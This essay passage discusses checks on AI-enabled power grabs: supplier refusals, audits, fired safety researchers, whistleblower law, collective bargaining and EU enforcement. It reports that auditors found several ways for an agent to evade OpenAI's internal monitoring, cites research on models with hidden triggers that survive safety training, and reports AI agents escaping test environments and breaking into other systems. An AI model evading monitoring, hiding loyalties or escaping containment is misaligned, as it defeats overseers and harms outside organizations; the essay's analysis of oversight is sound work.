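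Nobody has tested such a rule in a real power grab. General warnings against dishonesty did little to stop most of the models in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments, though those models are now old. Gradual power grabs would be especially hard to recognize. A request to rank civil servants by how often they miss deadlines looks ordinary, even if it comes from someone who plans to replace the disloyal ones.

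Customers can also switch suppliers. In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and OpenAI made a deal with the department. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits. If so, Anthropic's refusal may have helped to set a standard. But the government also punished Anthropic for refusing, which gives the next supplier a reason to compromise.

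### Audits and staff who object

An outside audit can check whether a company follows its own rules. In the summer of 2026, two researchers from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. This is good evidence that an audit can change what a company does, at least when the company invited the auditors.

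Audits for secret loyalties are less proven. Researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a hidden trigger appeared, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. If auditors miss a loyalty, a clean report could be worse than no report, because people would trust the model more.

Auditors often depend on employees to tell them where to look. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press, Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied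 that talking to METR was his job. The three also said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. Both could be partly true, since someone can raise a real concern and break a confidentiality rule by doing so. Either way, the company decides what counts as a breach, and an employee who is unsure will probably say less.

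Legislators can move part of that decision elsewhere. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain safety staff at large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can look into it. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients. Adding them would protect a wider range of useful conversations, but it could make companies more reluctant to let evaluators in or to share information with their own staff.

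### Bargaining over work and data

Hollywood's screenwriters have come closer than the Norwegian metalworkers to deciding how employers use a technology. After a 148-day strike in 2023, their union won a contract that forbids studios to make writers use AI and requires studios to tell writers when AI wrote material they are given. The studios agreed because they could not make new shows without writers, so striking would give little leverage to a union whose members AI can replace.

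An essay in The New Republic argues that many office workers will lose their jobs before they begin to think of themselves as a group that could organize. It argues that they should own part of the AI instead, and discusses Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to move half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend. Whether this would change who controls the companies depends on who votes the shares. The current managers would stay in control if the fund only collected dividends, but if it voted its shares, the officials who ran it would gain great power.

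Vincent and colleagues propose collective bargaining over data. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so a single journalist or scientist can rarely make an AI company pay for it. If thousands of them negotiated through one organization, it could ask for money, reports on how the company used their work, and limits on what the company built with it. Competition authorities would have to agree, because rival publishers who set terms together may be breaking antitrust law. AI companies might accept such terms in return for a steady supply of reliable new material.

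Payment alone would share the profits without changing who decides. Limits on use would go further, but AI companies have the most reason to resist them and already have the data they trained on. High prices for data could even protect the largest AI companies from smaller competitors that cannot afford it. The organization that bargains for the creators could also serve some of them better than others, as the printers' union did.

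### The European Union's new powers

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine the companies that provide them. Unlike an invited audit, these powers do not depend on a company's goodwill. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, which would make its maximum fine about $2 billion. A company with hundreds of billions in spending commitments could survive that. Losing the European market would hurt it more, but would also hurt European businesses that rely on its models, which may make the Commission hesitate.

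The powers are too new for anyone to know how well they work. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organizations' systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research puts such testing beyond the Commission's reach. If they are right, Europe can regulate the models that companies sell but has much less control over those they keep for internal use. A small group inside a company would be most likely to use these internal models.
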